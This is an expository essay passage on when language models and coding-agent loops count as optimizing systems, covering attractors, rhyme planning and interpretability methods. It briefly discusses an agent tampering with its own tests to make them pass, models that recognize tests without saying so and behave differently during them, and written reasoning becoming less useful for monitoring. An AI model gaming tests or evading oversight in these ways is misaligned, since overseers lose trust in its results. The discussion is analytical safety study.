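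A later result links context to gradient descent but doesn't settle the question. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that giving a transformer block some context has exactly the same effect on its output as removing the context and making a particular small change to the block's weights. The equivalent change grows as the model reads more tokens, and one can write the sequence of changes as gradient descent. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the designs of real language models, including Llama and Gemma. But in general each query needs its own change, so no single new set of weights can replace the prompt.

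Any sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent if the loss may differ at every step. Suppose a number w goes from 5 to 2 to 9. With a step size of 1, this is gradient descent on the loss 3w for the first step and −7w for the second. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark. Their result holds even for a network with random weights. They find the particular form of the gradient more meaningful, because it measures how much each new token changes the output of attention. But choosing a loss to fit whatever the network does is like giving the brick the objective of doing whatever it does, so the theorem is no reason to count every transformer as an optimizer.

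### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a large language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

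As in the Sokoban experiments, the researchers then changed the plan. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they added the feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

The objective here is roughly to find a word that rhymes and suits the first line. This differs from both the squared error in the regression networks and the training objective of predicting text, though rhyming helps to predict poems. The model considers at least two candidates and uses one if the other is removed, which looks like a small search. The experiment doesn't show that some part of the model scores each candidate, so it doesn't settle whether the model meets a strict reading of the internal-search definition.

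The line ending in "green" also suggests that one process in the model picks the last word and another builds a sentence towards it, even if that word doesn't rhyme. The second process resembles the loop in the profit program, which worked with whatever number it received. The chosen word is like the dial of a thermostat, because a small change to it redirects the whole line.

This plan already extends beyond a single pass. The model forms it at the line break, then writes the line over several more passes, each of which can use the earlier activations through attention. An analyst who treated each pass as a separate system would find the model choosing words in one pass and mostly carrying out the plan in the others.

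### Two Claude models in conversation

In a forum reply about what separates real optimizers from things we merely describe as optimizing, one commenter argued that base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, are less like optimizers than the Go program AlphaGo. A small change to a base model's first prompt can lead it to do something completely different, while AlphaGo tries to win every game. By this standard, some assistant models look surprisingly like optimizers when they talk to each other.

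Anthropic described one such case in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The company connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness. They then moved on to gratitude and to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average.

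Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training. The company had also seen it in other Claude models, which is some evidence that it wasn't a quirk of one training run, though the models share much of their training. In automated tests where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. The basin of attraction therefore includes most open-ended beginnings, but a much smaller share of those with an assigned task or role.

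A slight tendency in each reply could produce all this. To use invented numbers, if each turn covers 10% of the remaining distance to the final state, the conversation has covered 52% of the distance after seven turns and 96% after thirty. If one copy is replaced with a person who wants to discuss something else, and each of that person's replies undoes half of the drift so far, the conversation never gets beyond about 18%, although the model is the same. On this account, the attractor is a property of the pair, and someone who examined the model's replies one at a time might see only a slight tendency toward philosophy.

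Under the robust-convergence definition, such a pair is an optimizing system to the extent that it returns to its path after a disturbance. The directed conversations that ended in the same place suggest that it sometimes does. The definition doesn't require anyone to have wanted the result. The ball in the valley has no desires, and nobody stored the mirror image in the Hopfield network. The pair would also score highly under the improbability definition, because very few conversations between people end this way. The target can be described briefly and used to predict how further conversations between copies will go, unlike a sequence of coin flips that someone declares to be the goal after seeing it.

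The internal-search definition requires evidence that a model searches for ways to reach the state, and one of Anthropic's observations counts against this. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but typically not having reached the later spiritual stage. A system trying to reach that stage would have had a reason to continue. The pair therefore seems to converge as a ball rolling into a basin does, and the attractor is poor evidence of a goal inside either copy. It could still matter for safety, since two agents might drift away from their task without either planning to.

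### A coding agent and its loop

Unlike a conversation, an agent loop includes a measurement of success. In a typical coding agent, a fairly simple program sends the language model instructions and parts of a code base. The model replies with edits or commands, and the program carries them out and adds the results to the model's next prompt. If the task is to make a set of tests pass, the loop can continue until they do.

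Suppose a feature needs 12 separate edits, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If it writes them all once, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or 54%. If the tests reveal every wrong edit and the model retries each one once, the chance rises to 97%. After a third round it is 99.8%. The model is no better at writing code than it was in the first round, so the improvement comes from feedback, as it did for the heated room.

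The loop also repairs damage. If someone undoes one of the edits while the agent is working, a test fails, the failure appears in the next prompt, and the model makes the edit again or finds another solution. If each of the 12 edits can be present or missing, the code base has 4,096 possible states, and the agent should bring all of them to the one in which every edit is present, a narrowing of 12 bits.

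| System | What happens if someone undoes an edit | Where the target is |
|---|---|---|
| The model, run once | Nothing, because the model has finished its output | In the prompt, if anywhere |
| The model and its loop, without access to the files | The model may revise its own draft, but can't detect the change | In the prompt |
| The model, its loop and the code base | A test fails and the model repairs the code | In the instructions and the tests |

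Only the system in the last row clearly meets the robust-convergence definition for the target of working code. It may also meet the internal-search definition, even if the model never searches within a single pass, because the whole system produces candidate edits, scores them with the tests and keeps the successful ones. The tests are an explicit, readable objective, but they are files in the code base, so the objective is inside the system only if the code base is part of it.

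The tests also determine what counts as damage. If someone undoes an edit that no test covers, the agent may never notice. If the agent can change the tests, the target set includes states in which the code is broken and the failing tests are gone. This is like the candle under the thermostat's sensor, except that a capable agent might tamper with the tests itself. Making the test files read-only would put many of those states out of the agent's reach without changing the model's weights.

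Some of the steering does take place in the model, because it uses the feedback it receives. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studied prompts that contain earlier outputs with their scores. Several language models shifted their new outputs towards the high-scoring examples, and their attention to an example was strongly correlated with its score. The paper compares this with policy gradient methods, which are reinforcement learning algorithms that make an action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. It proves that attention layers with certain weights can combine examples in a similar way. As with gradient descent, the proof shows what such layers could do, and the experiments show only that real models behave in a broadly similar way. Still, a loop with scores does more than filter random attempts, since each attempt can build on earlier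 ones.

A coding agent can do either selection or control in Demski's sense. If it works on a private copy of the code, it can discard a bad attempt and lose only time. If it edits a running website, visitors see its mistakes. An engineer can therefore move the same model and loop from selection towards control by changing where the edits go.

### Crediting the model

Rohin Shah proposed the test by which the classifier counted as sorting rubbish. An object solves a task if adding it to its surroundings makes them an optimizing system for that task. Shah measured performance by how quickly the system reaches its target and how well it withstands disturbances. An "optimizing AI" is then a program that solves at least one interesting task.

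The coding model passes if the environment already includes the loop and the code base. It fails if the environment includes only the code base, because a file of weights on a disk does nothing. As in the recycling plant, the other necessary parts pass too, including the loop and the program that runs the tests.

Shah suggested requiring the system to withstand disturbances in human behaviour, to exclude accounting programs, which would otherwise pass. This distinguishes accounting software from a coding agent fairly well. If an accountant goes home early, the accounts stay unfinished, while a coding agent can keep working after its user has left. The requirement doesn't help determine how much the model, the loop and the test program each contribute, since all three keep running when the user leaves.

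Another problem Flint raised is how the object learns what its task is. In Flint's example, engineers tell a robot where to put a vase by entering a location in its memory. A robot with a different location in its memory is strictly a different object, so Flint suggested thinking of a function that turns each goal into an object. Shah had imagined that the environment would include a description of the task. For a language model, the question is whether the prompt is part of the model or part of its surroundings. One model solves thousands of tasks if the prompt is part of the surroundings, but counting the prompt as part of the model gives thousands of objects that each solve one task.

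Before coding agents were common, another participant in the discussion described a system much like them. A very large model would learn to predict data from the real world, and a separate interface, either learned or written by hand, would take in tasks and determine how to query the model. Together they might perform a wide range of tasks as well as a person, so the combined system would be an optimizing AI even though neither part would be one by itself. The participant didn't think this resembled mesa-optimization.

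Shah had argued that if deep learning led to human-level AI, it would be through mesa-optimization. Deep learning needs too many examples to train a separate system for every task, so training would have to produce a system that could handle new tasks itself. In reply to the participant, Shah explained that the claim was about the whole system. Shah disliked the 2019 definition and usually used "mesa-optimization" more loosely, to mean that running the model carries out a computation that does reasoning. The combined system qualifies under this looser definition. Shah thought Flint's framework had the advantage of making "search" and "mesa-objective" less natural ideas.

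The looser meaning is useful for predicting what a complete system can do, but less useful for deciding what to inspect. In the participant's system, the interface might contain the objective in readable code, where an engineer could change it. But companies now also train language models inside agent loops, rewarding them when they complete tasks. This training could give the weights a tendency to pursue passing tests, or high scores in general. The tendency would persist if the model were used with a different interface, and inspecting the interface wouldn't reveal it.

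### How much the weights can reveal

Filan wanted a check that people could apply before running a system. For an agent loop, even a perfect reading of the weights would give only part of the answer, because the same weights can work towards different programs if someone changes the tests. That reading could still show whether the model can plan and whether it has tendencies that the prompt doesn't mention.

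Nobody can yet read a large model in this way. Several studies have only partly explained planning in the Sokoban network, which is much smaller than large language models with their billions of parameters or more. In the paper on rhymes, Anthropic's researchers wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Each explanation covered how the model handled one prompt, so it did not show what the model might do with others.

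The methods can also find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues describe similar failures in AI research, where probes and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The study of look-ahead in chess did some of this by comparing its probe with one trained on a random network.

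In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata is more hopeful about using individual neurons to explain what a network does. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make neurons almost useless for such explanations. The figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. If they are right, researchers could study neurons directly instead of first training a second model to untangle them. They would still have to find out how the neurons work together, since knowing that a neuron responds to "rabbit" doesn't show whether the model is planning a rhyme or processing text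 about a pet.

Another approach translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative ones. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

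The method also requires running the model, because activations exist only while a model is processing something, so it can't provide the check Filan wanted. Running a model in a closed test environment before release is a reasonable substitute, but inspectors see only how the model responds to the inputs they thought of. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it.

Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. It now prioritizes work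 that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
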